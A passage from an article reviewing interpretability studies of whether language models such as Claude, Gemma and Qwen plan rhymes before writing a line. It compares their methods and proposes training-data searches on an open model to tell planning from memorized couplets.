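Scale explains part of the disagreement. The clearest failures come from models with about 2 billion parameters, and no Gemma-3 model smaller than 27 billion used the line break. But Gemma 2 9B did use it, while Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, didn't. The design or training of particular models must also matter. Tokenization alone doesn't explain the difference. Gemma treats the comma and the line break as two tokens where Qwen and Llama combine them, but so do the smaller Gemma-3 models that didn't use the line break.

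The studies also found features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from a finished rhyme to find the features behind it. Jacopin had no such graphs for his transcoders, so he selected features by the words they promote. This method favours features that make the model output a word immediately, which may be why "around" ended up at the start of the line. But his last experiment didn't depend on features, so the choice of features can't explain the negative result for Gemma 2 2B.

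Definitions matter most for the disagreement between Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen, who both tested Qwen-3 models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the rest of the second line led to the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and tested whether the steered words led to the new rhyme better than the original words did. A line that makes its rhyme only slightly more likely could pass the first test and fail the second.

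Intervening at some positions can also make planning hard to distinguish from improvisation. Changing the model's activity at the last word of the first line is a little like giving it a different word to rhyme with. A model that improvises would also switch rhymes, because it attends to that word near the end of its own line. A switched rhyme is therefore evidence of planning only if the words leading up to it also change to fit the new rhyme.

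Even the term "planning site" has caused confusion. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally used it for the final position before the rhyme and presented the result as a replication of the Claude finding. A correction in July 2026 explained that the effect occurred at only one position, as in Claude, but this position was not the line break.

The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Many models represent the rhyme early, but few use the line break to control it. The evidence that a model writes a whole line towards a chosen word is strongest for Claude. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude with another method, so they can't tell how much of this difference comes from the model and how much from the tools.

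### Planning, improvisation and retrieval

These experiments mainly test when a model selects the last word of a line. Early selection doesn't show that the model composed the line, because the model could also select the last word of a retrieved line early.

| | Last word chosen at the end | Last word settled before the line |
|---|---|---|
| **The model composes the line** | Improvisation | Planning |
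| **The model retrieves the line** | Reciting one word at a time | Reciting with the ending already represented |

Suppose the carrot couplet had appeared in thousands of training documents. After reading the first line, Claude might activate a representation of "rabbit" as part of its stored memory of the couplet. Suppressing that representation could disrupt the recitation, removing both "like" and "rabbit". The intervention would then meet Hanna and Ameisen's forward and backward conditions, and could also pass Nainani and colleagues' tests, even though Claude had not composed anything. This concern is realistic because Du and colleagues' small transformer relied on an intermediate step even for answers it had memorized.

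A model could also retrieve something smaller than a couplet. It might have stored "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it", or a phrase such as "like a starving" followed by an animal. The model can retrieve the rhyme word and still compose the line, just as it can retrieve "Texas" and still compose the answer about Dallas. The line is compositional because the model uses the chosen word to work out the words before it.

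### Evidence against a memorized couplet

The lines Claude wrote towards injected words are the best evidence on this question. "Light" and "green" don't rhyme, so rhyme is unlikely to have led many poems to follow a line about moonlight with one about a green meadow. If Claude had been reciting a stored continuation of the first line, injecting "green" should have disrupted it. Instead, Claude wrote a fluent line that leads to "green".

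After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the "rabbit" injection led Claude to write "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", a line that probably doesn't appear in any document. In another poem, the same injection produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare". If the feature had triggered a stored line ending in "rabbit", we wouldn't expect "hare". The result makes more sense if the feature represents the animal and Claude used it to write a suitable line.

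However, Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from their successes, and did not report searching for the lines in Claude's training text. "The meadow's verdant green" sounds like a stock phrase, which Claude might have retrieved whole once "green" was active. Like the California swap, the injections also don't show that Claude composed its original output, because it could have recited the carrot couplet and still been able to compose a line ending in "green".

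Hanna and Ameisen tried to keep memorized couplets out of their tests. They had Qwen-3 32B write first lines on 43 topics, from childhood memories to the weather, and kept 985 after checking them by hand. Published poems are unlikely to contain these exact lines, so the models probably had no stored second line to recite.

New first lines don't rule out stored rhymes, though. After "Whispers of wind through the emerald trees", both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models ended their lines with "breeze". Both of the largest models rhymed "breath" with "death". A model could have learned these familiar pairs as direct associations between words that often end neighbouring lines. The first lines are also formulaic, since three of the five published examples begin with "Whispers of".

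The evidence therefore has a gap. The set of first lines most clearly designed to avoid memorized couplets was used on Qwen-3 models, which showed little backward planning. The most convincing evidence of planning comes from Claude, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Claude's training text contained the carrot couplet.

### Do rhyme features come from web poetry?

In the prolepsis paper, Jacopin suggests that Gemma 2 2B has features for rhymes because poems and nursery rhymes are common on the web. The model rhymed slightly more often, 81% of the time instead of 78%, when the prompt marked the rhyming words with the HTML tag for strong emphasis, which Jacopin calls direct evidence that the model learned from poetry on web pages.

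The suggestion is plausible, but this evidence is weak. A rise of three percentage points is small, and emphasis might draw attention to a word even in a model that had never seen a poem in HTML. The paper does not count how often poems, or particular rhymes, appear in any training text.

The way Jacopin found the features is a bigger problem. He searched a transcoder for features whose most strongly promoted token was an ordinary English word, and found 287. He then used a pronouncing dictionary to group the words by rhyme. One group contained "we", "be", "he", "she" and "me", and another "found", "round", "around" and "ground". But each of these words had its own feature, and many common English words rhyme. Sorting a list of common words by sound would produce such groups even if the model had never learned to rhyme.

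Jacopin applied a stricter standard when he looked for features specific to cooking. He dismissed features for "ground" because they represented the ordinary adjective rather than ground beef, but he counted a feature for the same word towards a rhyme group. A fairer test would compare the rhyme groups with those in a random sample of equally common words, and check whether the features respond differently when a word ends a line of verse.

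Other models do seem to have features for sounds. Hanna and Ameisen found separate Qwen-3 features for the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme, which responded to several spellings of the same sound. The model may have learned these features from poetry, but it could also have learned about pronunciation from dictionaries, song lyrics or spelling mistakes. Even if it did learn them from poetry, it could use them to compose new rhymes, so that wouldn't be evidence of retrieval.

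### Searching for the rhyme in an open model

None of the models in these studies has public training text, so outsiders can't have searched it for the rhymes. They could instead search the training text of an OLMo model, which is public.

The researchers would first have to check that the model plans, because a model that only improvises would not be useful for this test. Ma and Rui's method is a good starting point because it needs only a few pairs of prompts and no transcoder. If replacing the state at the line break changes the rhyme, the researchers could inject individual words there and see whether the model writes a line that leads to them. If the rhyme doesn't change, they should look for signs of planning at the last word of the first line, where a changed rhyme would be harder to interpret.

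They could then generate several hundred couplets from new first lines and search all stages of the training data for three things:

- **The finished couplet.** Ma and Rui's models wrote the rhyme about eight tokens after the line break, and Barmina and colleagues found partial matches of about that length even for sentences that were not in the training text. A match for part of the second line therefore means little. A match that includes the end of the first line as well would be much stronger evidence of recitation.
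- **The closing phrase.** For the carrot couplet, this would mean searching for "like a starving rabbit" and for the same phrase with other animals.
- **The rhyme pair.** A search for "grab it" near "rabbit" would also return pages about catching rabbits, so a program would have to check whether both expressions end neighbouring lines. Web pages can lose their line breaks when developers extract the text, so the researchers should also count pairs that are roughly one line apart.

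The researchers need a comparison to interpret the counts. For each rhyme the model chose, they could find an equally common word that also fits the first line but is rarely rhymed with that line's last word. If the model strongly prefers the familiar pair, it may have stored the association. But poets choose rhymes partly to fit the subject, and a model that composes might choose "breeze" after "trees" for the same reason.

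Invented words would help separate these explanations. If the first line introduces a wizard named Vrayt, probably no training document pairs his name with "late" or "weight". The model could find a word ending in the same letters as the name by matching spelling alone, so "weight" would be a more informative rhyme.

| Test | The model recites the couplet | The model retrieves the rhyme and composes the line | The model finds the rhyme by sound and composes the line |
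|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the finished couplet | Finds it | Usually finds nothing | Usually finds nothing |
| Familiar or unfamiliar rhyme pair | Depends on the stored poem | Strongly prefers familiar pairs | Weaker preference |
| First line ending in an invented word | No stored couplet to recite | Usually fails to rhyme | Can still rhyme |
| Unrelated word injected at the line break | Recitation breaks down or continues unchanged | Writes a new line towards the word | Writes a new line towards the word |

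The researchers should also search for the lines the model writes towards injected words. If long parts of these lines are common phrases, the injection may only have triggered a stored ending. If the lines are new up to the last few words, and the model can still guess the injected word without the first line or the steering, that would be good evidence that it composed them.

The researchers could test whether the model relies on a stored rhyme pair by continuing to train two copies of an early checkpoint. They would remove every passage that rhymes two rarely paired words at the ends of lines from one copy's training data, and the same number of passages that use the words separately from the other's. If only the copy without the rhyme pair stopped choosing that rhyme, the original model had probably retrieved it. If both copies still represented the rhyming word at the line break and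 wrote towards it, the model would not have needed to see the two words rhymed.
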